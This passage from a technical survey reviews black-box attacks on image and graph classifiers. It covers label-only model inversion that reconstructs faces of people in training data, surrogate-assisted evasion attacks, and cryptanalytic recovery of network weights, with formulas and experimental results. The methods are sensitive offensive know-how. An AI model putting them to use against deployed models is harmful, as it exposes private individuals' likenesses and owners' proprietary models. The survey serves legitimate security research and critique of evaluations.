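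Zhou and colleagues point out the advantage of making each query a different image. A direct attack sends many slightly altered versions of one image, and the target's owner may notice. MAZE loses some of this advantage because estimating a gradient also requires nearly identical queries.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of queries that data-free attacks need by pretraining the generator on other models, so that its training depends less on the target's outputs. An extraction attacker can also learn more from each query if the service explains its predictions.

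## 2019 to 2023: inversion takes up boundary search and surrogates

By 2016, attackers could evade a model that returned only labels, but the first attack to invert a deep network using only labels came in 2022. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) probed the decision boundary, much as hard-label evasion attacks do. Other inversion attacks of 2022 and 2023 relied on estimated gradients or on surrogates.

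### Searching through a generator

A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and very few combinations of those values look like a face. A deep network's confidence has many local peaks at combinations that don't, and a gradient search over raw pixels usually ends at one of these peaks.

Since 2020, most attacks have therefore searched over the input $z$ of an image generator $G$, minimising $L(f(G(z)),c)+\lambda R(z)$ as described in the first section. The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. After training, almost any $z$ gives a plausible face, so the search is far less likely to get stuck on a meaningless image. The GAN's training photographs need not show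 anyone the target was trained to recognise. For tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Kahla and colleagues trained the target on 1,000 people and the generator on 9,177 others.

Another approach, begun in 2019, trains an inversion model to turn the target's confidence vector back into an image. This avoids a search but works only if the target returns confidence scores.

### Away from the boundary

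Kahla and colleagues call their attack BREP-MI. It relies on the idea that the most typical members of a class lie far from its boundary. The margin of class $c$ at an input $x$ is

$$M_c(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x)$$

which is positive when the target predicts $c$. The attacker would like to maximise $M_c(G(z))$ but sees only whether it is positive.

The attacker generates random faces until the target labels one of them $c$. From its $z$, the attacker moves a distance $R$ in each of $N=32$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and queries the target with the resulting faces. The next step leads away from the directions that left the class:

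$$\hat g=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ \hat y_f(G(z+Ru_i))\neq c}u_i$$

Suppose $z$ is a vector of two values, the attacker tries only the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the first two lead out of the class. Then $\hat g$ is (−0.25, −0.25), which points away from both. If a step leads out of the class, the attacker undoes it and samples again. Once all 32 faces receive the label $c$, the attacker multiplies $R$ by 1.3 and continues. The attacker stops after 1,000 failed rounds at one radius.

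Kahla and colleagues recorded how often a separate evaluation model recognised the right person at each radius, for 300 people from CelebA:

| Radius reached | Share of people | Average rounds | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 37 | 23% |
| 4.39 | 100% | 157 | 56% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 336 | 72% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 747 | 80% |
| 16.31 | 20% | 940 | 70% |
| 21.21 | 2% | 1,122 | 60% |

The attacker has no photographs of the person to check against, so they can't tell which radius is best, but few searches get far enough for this to matter much.

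Hard-label evasion uses almost the same estimate. HopSkipJump, an attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, starts from an altered image on the boundary and also queries random points around it. It adds the directions that keep the wrong label and subtracts the others, whereas BREP-MI only subtracts. Random directions average to zero, so the BREP-MI estimate is on average half the HopSkipJump one and points the same way. After each step into the wrong class, the evasion attacker moves back towards the original photograph until the label is about to change, gradually following the boundary to a point close to the original, while the inversion attacker keeps moving away from the boundary.

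Kahla and colleagues say in an appendix that HopSkipJump inspired their proof that $\hat g$ follows the true gradient, and that their goal is the opposite of HopSkipJump's. They present the algorithm as following from the idea that the centre of a class represents it best. The paper therefore shows that they borrowed the mathematics from evasion, but not that they got the algorithm there.

The proof also shows why inversion needs larger spheres. For a linear model in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

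$$1-O\!\left(\frac{D^2(d-1)^2}{R^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance to the boundary. An evasion attacker on the boundary has $D=0$ and can use a tiny sphere. An inversion attacker deep inside the class learns nothing from a small one, because every point on it gets the same label. But the boundary of a deep network curves, and a second bound shows the estimate getting worse again once the sphere is too large. This fits the drop in accuracy at the largest radii.

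On three collections of faces, the attacks had these success rates:

| Private images | White-box, 2020 | White-box, 2021 | Inversion model with confidences | BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 32% | 82% | 1.7% | 76% |
| PubFig83 | 24% | 62% | 2.0% | 66% |
| FaceScrub | 19% | 48% | 0.5% | 36% |

The 2020 attack did worse than BREP-MI despite having full access to the model, because it maximises the score of a single point and can end on one whose neighbours score much lower. BREP-MI and the 2021 attack both search for a neighbourhood of points that score highly.

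The comparison with the inversion model is less informative. To get one typical face per person, Kahla and colleagues gave the model a vector with 100% confidence in that person, which is unlike most of the vectors it was trained on. They did not test any attack that combines confidences with a search through a generator, so the table doesn't show that labels are as useful as confidences.

BREP-MI's success depended heavily on the generator's training data. With a generator trained on FFHQ, a different collection of faces, its success on CelebA fell to 46%. On PubFig83, where the original generator had been trained on faces of only 33 people, switching to FFHQ raised success to 80%.

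### Estimating gradients from many labels at once

*Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) estimates gradients with the same formula that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used. It cites general work on optimisation for the formula rather than papers on evasion attacks.

Their targets classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, from each node's features and its connections. The attacker knows the features and correct labels and wants to find the connections. The attacker sends the target the features with a proposed set of connections, and looks for the set that makes the predicted labels most accurate. To make gradients possible, the attacker lets each connection take any value between 0 and 1, so the target must accept fractional connections.

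An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the cross-entropy, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the share of nodes that the target misclassifies. Ilyas and colleagues had needed many queries to turn labels into a graded score, but here one query returns a label for every node. Cora, for example, is a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, so the error rate can change in steps of less than 0.04 percentage points.

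The results below are the chance that the attack ranks a real connection above a pair of unconnected nodes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Graph | Comparing features, no queries | Estimated gradients | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 80.3% | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 88.9% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | – | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| US airports | – | 66.7% | 80.6% |

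On Citeseer, an attacker does better by assuming that papers with similar words cite each other, without querying the target. The blog and airport graphs have no features to compare, so the attack depends more on information from the target. On those graphs, the estimated gradients fall 10 to 14 points short of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report 10,000 queries per attack, for 100 steps with 100 directions each, although their formula takes two queries per direction. An alternative reinforcement learning attack used between 100,000 and 1.9 million queries and was less accurate on four of the five graphs tested.

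### A surrogate built for inversion

In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues introduced LOKT, an attack that trains a surrogate on the target's labels and then inverts the surrogate with white-box methods. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked a softmax model in the same order in 2016, copying it first and then inverting the copy.

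The surrogate can be trained on public photographs labeled by the target, but some people in the private training data resemble hardly anyone in those photographs, so their labels almost never appear. Inverting a surrogate trained this way succeeded for only 5.9% of people, and for 9.6% after data augmentation balanced the classes.

LOKT makes its own training images with a GAN whose generator also receives a requested person $y$. The discriminator $D$ has an extra output, $C$, that says which person an image shows. Write $x_f=G(z,y)$ for a generated image, $\tilde y$ for the label that the target gives it, and $x_p$ for a public photograph. The discriminator and classifier minimise

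$$L_{D,C}=-\mathbb E\big[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_f)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log P(\text{real}\mid x_p)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log P(\tilde y\mid x_f)\big]$$

and the generator minimises

$$L_G=\mathbb E\big[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_f)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log P(y\mid x_f)\big]$$

Suppose the attacker asks the generator for an image of person 12 and the target labels the result person 40. The attacker's classifier then learns to give the image the same label. The generator's loss is high because the classifier doesn't label the image person 12, so training adjusts the generator until the classifier does. As training continues, the target gives more images the requested label, and the rare classes gain examples. The generator learns only through the attacker's own classifier, so LOKT avoids the gradient estimates that MAZE needed. DaST had trained its generator for evasion in a similar way.

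With the same white-box attack as before, this surrogate raised the success rate to 42%, and a stronger attack raised it to 81%. Nguyen and colleagues then had the target label another 500,000 generated images and trained new surrogates on them. One new surrogate gave a success rate of 92.8%, and three used together gave 93.9%.

White-box inversion produces images that the surrogate scores highly, so LOKT works only if the target scores them highly too. It is not obvious why the target would, since the surrogate is trained on labels without confidences. Nguyen and colleagues explain this using earlier findings that networks learn general patterns before they fit unusual examples. Images that clearly show a person's typical features are easy to learn, so the surrogate soon gives them high scores, and the target tends to do the same. Atypical images tend to get low scores from the target and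 rarely get high ones from the surrogate. Among 500,000 generated images, most of those that the surrogate scored above 0.9 also scored highly on the target.

This evidence is incomplete because those images came straight from the generator, whereas an inversion attack optimises its images against the surrogate and may find ones that exploit the surrogate's mistakes. An evasion attacker faces the same risk when an adversarial example fools only the surrogate. LOKT's final success rates suggest that this problem is fairly rare for inversion on CelebA. The table compares LOKT's best version with BREP-MI and with the same white-box attack on the target.

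| Private images (target) | Public images | BREP-MI | LOKT | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (FaceNet64) | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| CelebA (VGG16) | CelebA | 57.4% | 87.3% | 97.0% |
| PubFig83 (FaceNet64) | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 99.6% |
| FaceScrub (FaceNet64) | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% | 92.5% |
| CelebA (FaceNet64) | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% | 95.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues also inverted an ordinary stolen copy, which they made with a leading hard-label extraction method and the same architecture as their best single surrogate. Inversion succeeded 67% of the time with the copy and 93% with the surrogate. They compared only the inversion results, so the copy may have done worse because it was made for a different purpose or because it agreed with the target less often.

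LOKT used 12.66 million queries to attack 300 people from CelebA. BREP-MI used 17.98 million, or about 60,000 per person. Kahla and colleagues had reported that 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person were enough to recover a representative image. The stopping rule may explain much of the difference, because the last 1,000 failed rounds take 33,000 queries and finding a first face with the right label takes additional queries.

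LOKT queries the target only to build its surrogate, which it does once. If BREP-MI needs the same number of queries for every person, LOKT needs fewer in total only when an attacker inverts at least 212 people, so BREP-MI is the better choice for a single face. But LOKT's surrogate covers all 1,000 people in the target, and inverting the other 700 would take no further queries.

### When most people never appear

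Face recognition models in use may recognise far more than 1,000 people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, sent 20,000 generated faces to a public model that recognises 8,631 people. The model assigned no faces to 65.9% of these people, and five or more to only 9%. Doubling the number of faces hardly helped, because the model assigned most of the new ones to people who already had many.

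With labels alone, BREP-MI would find no starting point for two in three people in those 20,000 queries. When the target returns full scores, each query gives a score for every person, even those who never rank first. Li and colleagues used these scores to train a surrogate with 2,500 queries, inverted it, and refined each face with another 1,000 queries to the target. Attacking 50 people took 52,500 queries, about 5% of what the best earlier attack using confidence scores would have needed. Unlike LOKT's attacker, theirs also starts with a face recogniser pretrained on other people.

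BREP-MI and LOKT remain the standard examples of label-only inversion. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) names both in its overview of the field, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites BREP-MI as evidence that label changes alone can guide an attack. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) uses a much simpler method, in which the attacker makes examples of each class with generative AI and picks one at random to represent it. For a class such as "dog", this gives a picture of a dog but reveals almost nothing about the private photographs. It can't reveal the face of a private person the generator has never seen.

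### Adversarial examples as training data

Evasion also helped older attacks that train an inversion model. Such a model learns to minimise average pixel error, which depends mostly on large, colourful areas. The details that identify a person may contribute little to this error, so a reconstruction can be close to the original and still get the wrong label, like an adversarial example.

In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the inversion model's training in two ways. They trained a surrogate on the queries already made, and penalised the inversion model whenever the surrogate classified a reconstruction differently from the original. They also made adversarial versions of the training photographs with SimBA, an evasion attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the target's confidence. They added each altered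 photograph to the training set with the target's new confidence vector. The inversion model was therefore trained on pairs of almost identical photographs with very different vectors, and had to learn which small details changed the vector.

The people in the attacker's photographs aren't among the target model's classes, so the photographs have no correct label to change. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues altered each photograph until none of its original top $k$ classes, ranked by confidence, remained in the top $k$. If a photograph's top three classes are 2, 3 and 4, an altered version with 0, 1 and 7 counts as a success, but one with 0, 1 and 4 doesn't.

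| Training of the inversion model | Faces recognised (FaceScrub) | Digits recognised (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 12.4% | 72.5% |
| With the surrogate's penalty | 20.4% | 90.4% |
| With the penalty and adversarial examples | 31.7% | 94.1% |

The adversarial examples did not help without the penalty. Examples that fooled the target more often were not always better for training. When the share that fooled it rose from 82% to 97%, the recognition rate for faces fell from 35% to 20%, perhaps because the changes had become more than four times as large. Making the examples on the surrogate saved many queries to the target and lowered the recognition rate only slightly, from 35% to 33%.

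However, the pixel error for faces rose from 0.203 to 0.240, so the reconstructions were slightly further from the original photographs even though a classifier recognised them more easily. Neither measure tests whether they look more like the person.

### Recognised without a likeness

Almost all these success rates are measured with an evaluation model trained on the same private images as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of the faces the evaluation model accepts are Type I adversarial examples, an unusual kind that looks like something else to a person but keeps the original label. A failed reconstruction fits this description when the target still assigns it to the right person. If Type I examples transfer, the evaluation model will accept them too, inflating the measured success.

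To test this, they gave evaluation models reconstructions already judged not to show the right person. As a control, they used photographs of unrelated people, each paired with a random person from the private set.

| Private images | Evaluation model | Failed reconstructions accepted | Unrelated photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
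| CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

These are shares of the failed reconstructions, not of all reconstructions. The control is also rather weak, because a failed reconstruction may still have the right hair or face shape, while a random photograph usually has neither. Photographs of strangers whom the target misclassifies as the right person would make a fairer comparison. Even so, an evaluation model that accepts nearly every failure can't separate good reconstructions from bad ones. Ho and colleagues used multimodal language models as judges instead, and found high rates of false successes across 27 combinations of attack, target and data.

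The CelebA row applies directly to LOKT, which used the same white-box attack and a similar evaluation model. Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to compare reconstructions with five real photographs, and participants preferred LOKT's reconstructions to BREP-MI's 64% of the time. That ranks the two attacks but doesn't show how often either produced a true likeness.

A true likeness does not have to match any particular training photograph either. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely attacks reconstruct individual training images and found that many of these images resist even the most advanced attack.

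## 2019 to 2024: dividing queries between the surrogate and the attack

Transfer from a surrogate takes one query per image but often fails, while gradient estimation is more reliable but can take thousands of queries. Since 2019, many evasion attacks have combined the two. Some, according to the survey by Suya and colleagues, use a surrogate to give the query attack a better starting point or better directions to try. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, which amounts to an extraction attack limited to the region around the images under attack.

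### Starting from a failed example

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest combination, and three of its authors later helped write the survey. The attacker makes an adversarial example on several local models at once and tests it on the target. If it fails, the attacker starts a gradient-estimation attack from the failed example instead of the original image, while keeping the result within the permitted distance of the original. Suya and colleagues reasoned that different models have similar decision boundaries, so a failed example should at least be closer to the class the attacker wants.

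They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, aiming for an especially unlikely wrong class each time. The target models returned their confidence in every class. The two query attacks were NES, the method of Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, and AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that needs fewer queries and, like NES, estimates gradients along random directions. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example found.

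| Data, query attack | Transferred at once | All images: original start | All images: hybrid | Images that did not transfer: original start | Images that did not transfer: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

Images that fail to transfer are also harder to attack directly. On MNIST, they took twice as many queries as the average image, so one-query transfers alone would have lowered the overall average only to about 1,000 queries. The rest of the reduction came from better starting points. On ImageNet, almost no images transferred, and nearly all of the 23% reduction in queries came from the starting points.

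The local models can also help an attacker choose which images to attack. If an attacker needs ten adversarial examples and doesn't care which of 100 ImageNet photographs they come from, attacking the most promising photographs first saves over 70% of the queries. Suya and colleagues started with the images that took the fewest steps to alter on the local models, and tested each altered image on the target with a single query. They then ranked the images that failed by how close the target's output was to the desired class.

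### Directions worth trying

How to use a surrogate's gradients is less obvious. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* found that gradients from different models were almost perpendicular to each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Liu and colleagues had found on ImageNet, and it does not use the surrogate's gradients to guide the search.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found a way to use them anyway. Their method gives every class $k$ a random weight $w_k$ between −1 and 1 and finds the direction in which the weighted sum of the surrogate's logits $s_k$ rises fastest:

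$$v=\frac{\nabla_x\sum_k w_k s_k(x)}{\big\|\nabla_x\sum_k w_k s_k(x)\big\|}$$

Each new set of weights gives a new direction $v$. The attacker then measures the slope of the target's loss along each $v$, as Ilyas and colleagues did along purely random directions. If a direction from the surrogate is wrong for the target, the attacker wastes a query or two but doesn't move along it.

A short calculation shows why this can work even when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 classes, every $v$ at a given image is a combination of the same 1,000 gradients, so all these directions lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. The image has 150,528. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and that smaller space. If the directions are spread evenly within the space, a typical one has a cosine of about $c/\sqrt{1000}$ with the target's gradient, compared with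 $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ for a random change to every pixel. The surrogate therefore helps whenever

$$c>\sqrt{\frac{1000}{150{,}528}}\approx 0.08$$

Tashiro and colleagues tested this on 300 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 target. ODS-RGF, their version of gradient estimation, used one surrogate and took 1,043 queries on average for a targeted attack that limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The same attack took 3,141 queries with random directions, and an older method that mixes the surrogate's loss gradient into the estimate took 2,296. The surrogate has to be trained, because directions from untrained networks did not produce varied outputs on the target.

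### Learning from the answers

A query attack produces many labelled images, and an attacker can train the surrogate on them without making more queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, this retraining helped on MNIST, where the share of examples that transferred rose from 61% to 75% and the AutoZOOM attack needed 194 queries instead of 282. It hurt on CIFAR-10, where the share fell from 66% to 20% and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459. Suya and colleagues suspected that the new training images were too similar to one another, since each attack produces many versions of a single photograph.

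Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, made use of that similarity. When an attacker changes an image slightly from $x$ to $x'$, the change in the target's confidence reveals its slope in that direction. Their attack, LeBA, trains the surrogate $g$ to have the same slope by minimising

$$\Big(\nabla_x\log g_y(x)\cdot(x'-x)-\gamma\big[\log f_y(x')-\log f_y(x)\big]\Big)^2$$

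where $y$ is the true class and $\gamma$ corrects for a general difference in steepness between the two models. Suppose a query lowers the target's confidence in "fox" from 0.60 to 0.57, so its logarithm falls by 0.051, but the surrogate's gradient predicts a fall of only 0.020. With $\gamma=1$, training makes the surrogate steeper in that direction. LeBA also trains the surrogate to match the confidences themselves, but matching the slopes helped more.

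LeBA alternates between transfer attacks made on a surrogate model and SimBA's trial-and-error changes, and it uses the surrogate's gradient to set which pixels SimBA is most likely to try. The surrogate was a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack in tests on 1,000 images.

| Target | SimBA, no surrogate | Fixed surrogate | Updated surrogate (LeBA) | Square attack, no surrogate |
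|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 875 | 296 | 244 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | 874 | 187 | 179 | 401 |
| VGG-16 | 423 | 166 | 146 | 142 |
| Inception-V4 | 1,150 | 420 | 347 | 476 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1,516 | 555 | 514 | 670 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from having a surrogate at all. Updating the surrogate cuts queries by another 5% to 18%, with the smallest gain on ResNet-50, perhaps because the surrogate, a ResNet-152, already resembles it. On VGG-16, the Square attack, which uses no surrogate, did slightly better than LeBA.

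The updated surrogate also helped with images it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues froze it after the first 1,000 images and attacked 1,000 others. Attacks on Inception-V3 took an average of 151 queries, down from 183 with the original surrogate. The attacker had therefore extracted something general about the target while carrying out ordinary evasion attacks. But the benefit depended on the surrogate, and updating a VGG-16 surrogate made no difference against Inception-V3.

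Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, confine extraction to a much smaller region. For each image under attack, they take a random sample of 10,000 images, pick the 300 or so most similar to it, have the target label them, and train a small surrogate on those labels. If an adversarial example made on the surrogate fails against the target, they add it to the training set with the target's label, shrink the search region and train a new surrogate. They prove that this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that each surrogate fits all its labels confidently and can be fooled inside the shrinking region, and the guarantee cannot hold if the target has no adversarial examples there. The attacker also needs about 300 more labels from the target for every new image.

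### Train or test?

If an attacker has 1,000 queries and no ready-made surrogate, each query used to train one leaves one fewer for testing adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues trained first and attacked afterwards, without examining when best to switch. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) treats each query as a new choice between training and testing. This is a two-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between two slot machines without knowing how often either pays out.

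A test succeeds if the adversarial example fools the target, and a training query succeeds if the new label improves the surrogate's cross-validated accuracy in predicting the target's other labels. Before each query, the attacker draws a plausible success rate for testing and another for training, each from a Beta distribution based on that option's record so far, and takes the option with the higher draw. Suppose six of ten tests and three of ten training queries have succeeded. The draws average $7/12$ for testing and $4/12$ for training, since each distribution starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The attacker will usually test but sometimes train, and will shift towards training if the tests begin to fail.

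Calzavara and colleagues compared AMEBA with 15 fixed splits, which used between 100 and 800 queries for training. They used a linear surrogate, targets that returned only labels, and a budget of 1,000 queries, including 100 already used for an initial training set. Against a random forest trained to detect spam, AMEBA produced 395 successful adversarial examples, while the best fixed split produced 245. The figures were 411 and 290 on a set of genetic data, but only 241 and 230 on a set of wine measurements. With 3,000 queries against four neural networks trained on MNIST, AMEBA beat the best split by 22% to 40%. A real attacker would not know the best split in advance, so AMEBA would be useful even if it only matched that split.

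The spam results also show that a higher transfer rate doesn't always mean a better attack. Between 78% and 84% of AMEBA's examples fooled the random forest, compared with 89% to 94% of those from the best fixed splits, but AMEBA tested many more examples.

However, the comparison was not quite even. After the first training set, 900 queries and 900 images to attack remained. A fixed split took its extra training images from those 900, so it had exactly one query left for each remaining image, and it left that query unused if the attack could not make the image fool even the surrogate. AMEBA took training images from a separate pool and retried images that had failed on the surrogate after training it further. When Calzavara and colleagues discarded these images instead, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed split against both kinds of tree-based spam filter they tested. So much of its advantage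 there came from second attempts with a better surrogate, not just from choosing when to switch.

### Giving every attack the same surrogates

Unequal comparisons can also make a hybrid attack look better than it is. Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS-RGF, which used four surrogates, with the Square attack, which used none. They described Square as the best attack for someone without surrogates, and their results listed the number of surrogates each attack used. In their targeted test, which allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.05, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square.

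Suya and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker with four surrogates can also use them with the Square attack. Their Hybrid-Square attack makes an adversarial example on the surrogates, tests it on the target, and runs the Square attack only if the example fails. They used the same experimental setup as Tashiro and colleagues.

| Attack | Surrogates used | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
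| Square | 0 | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 4 | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 4 | 100% | 117 |

This reverses the original result, in which ODS-RGF beat a baseline that had no surrogates. When the baseline could use the surrogates too, it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* had used the idea before ODS-RGF appeared.

The low average suggests that almost every example transferred. If a share $p$ of the images transfer and the rest need $q$ further queries each, the average is

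$$1+(1-p)\,q$$

With $q=2{,}317$, an average of 117 requires $p$ to be about 95%. The share could be lower only if the remaining images took fewer queries than usual. In 2019, only 3.4% of targeted examples had transferred on ImageNet, although that test targeted the least likely class and this one chose target classes at random. Transfer attacks had also improved a great deal. In the survey's tests on another ImageNet model, one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% just from running longer on the attacker's computer, which uses no queries.

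The result shows that an attacker with good surrogates should try transfer before anything more elaborate. It doesn't show that Square is better for images that fail to transfer, because ODS-RGF did not get a transfer attempt first in this comparison. For untargeted attacks under the same limit, ODS-RGF had needed more queries than Square even in the original comparison (78 versus 60), despite using surrogates.

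### What the surrogates would have cost

The 117 queries do not include any used to obtain the four surrogates, which were ready-made models trained on ImageNet, like the target. An attacker on a private model might have to build a surrogate by extraction. Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.3 million queries to copy an ImageNet-scale classifier. Hybrid-Square saves 2,200 queries per image, so it would make up for those 1.3 million queries after about 590 images, provided that examples made on the copy transferred as well as those from the four pretrained models. The survey suggests using extraction to supply better surrogates but does not test it.

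A surrogate saves far fewer queries when it doesn't resemble the target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, in which ordinary surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's average from 2,632 queries to 2,532, a saving of 4%. Surrogates trained to resist attack in the same way raised the saving to 21%. However, they were worse than ordinary surrogates against an ordinary target, and no combination of the two kinds worked well against both targets.

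Training the surrogates on different data from the target model weakens the attack less. Tashiro and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes, excluding the classes of the attacked images, and used them to guide a targeted attack that had access only to the target model's predicted labels. After 10,000 queries, the median distance from the original image was 27.1 without surrogates, 8.4 with these surrogates and 3.8 with the four standard ones. However, the surrogates' and target model's training images both came from ImageNet, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack would work on a model trained on, for example, medical scans.

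A good surrogate helps most when the attacker can make few queries. The attack in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) follows a surrogate's gradients until they stop helping, then switches to the gradient estimate used in HopSkipJump. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 38% of the time within 100 queries, compared with 1% for HopSkipJump. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 82% and 61%. An older attack that also used a surrogate reached only 3% within 100 queries and 30% within 1,000, so having a surrogate is not enough by itself. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a pretrained surrogate that behaves much like the target.

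More recent work makes similar assumptions. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine surrogate gradients with random directions in another label-only attack. They report that it needs far fewer queries than 11 earlier methods. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks of this general type still depend on surrogates that transfer well or on extra training.

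### A confidence score that did not help

The survey's experiment with top-k answers tested attackers who had no surrogate or other data. The target returned only its top label and that label's confidence, and each targeted attack could use up to 100,000 queries. (Untargeted attacks are easier to adapt to such answers, because the correct class stays on top, with its confidence visible, until the attack succeeds.)

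Suya and colleagues changed the Square attack to start from an image of the desired class and move towards the original, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with NES. The attacker moves closer only once the loss falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold worked badly, so the researchers halved it whenever ten attempts in a row failed to bring the image closer.

The adapted attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, a hard-label attack, did better than both for most query budgets. Like the adapted attack, SignFlip keeps the desired class on top while approaching the original input. Comparing the adapted attack only with NES, the previous best method designed for top-k answers, would have hidden SignFlip's advantage. None of the three attacks had a surrogate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the confidence would be more useful in a hybrid attack.

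## 2020 to 2026: recovering exact weights from labels alone

Training a surrogate on the target's answers produces a network that behaves like the target but has different weights. Since 2020, cryptographers have tried to solve for the target's own weights, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic models. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to breaking a cipher. Ciphers and deep networks both alternate secret linear steps with publicly known non-linear ones, and an attacker who can choose the inputs may be able to work out the secret steps one layer at a time.

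### One neuron in two dimensions

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its output has a kink wherever one does.

Here is a network with two inputs and one neuron, in which the last three terms stand in for the rest of a larger network:

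$$s(x)=3\max(0,\;2x_1+x_2-4)+x_1-3x_2+5$$

The neuron switches along the line $2x_1+x_2=4$. Suppose that an attacker who can see $s$ has found a kink at $(2,0)$, where $s=7$. The attacker takes a small step $h$ forwards and backwards in some direction $u$ and computes the second difference

$$\frac{s(x+hu)+s(x-hu)-2s(x)}{h}$$

Everything linear cancels, which leaves $3|w\cdot u|$, where $w=(2,1)$ are the neuron's weights. With $h=0.01$, the results are:

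| Direction | Output after forward step | Output after backward step | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.07 | 6.99 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 7.00 | 7.03 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 7.07 | 7.02 | 9 |

The first weight is therefore twice the size of the second. They have the same sign, because with opposite signs the last result would be 3. Since the neuron switches at $(2,0)$, weights of 2 and 1 imply a bias of −4. The attacker can't tell these values from any positive multiple of them, but this doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate.

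The overall sign does matter, because a neuron with weights $(-2,-1)$ and a bias of 4 has the same second differences as the real one but is on where the real one is off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the second-difference method to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The attack in that 2020 paper had to try essentially every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time.

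Both attacks need very precise outputs. If the service rounded $s$ to one decimal place, the second differences in the table would come out as 10, 0 and 10. If it returned only labels, the attacker would usually see the same label on both sides of the kink and miss it. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed these attacks therefore regarded returning only labels as a defence.

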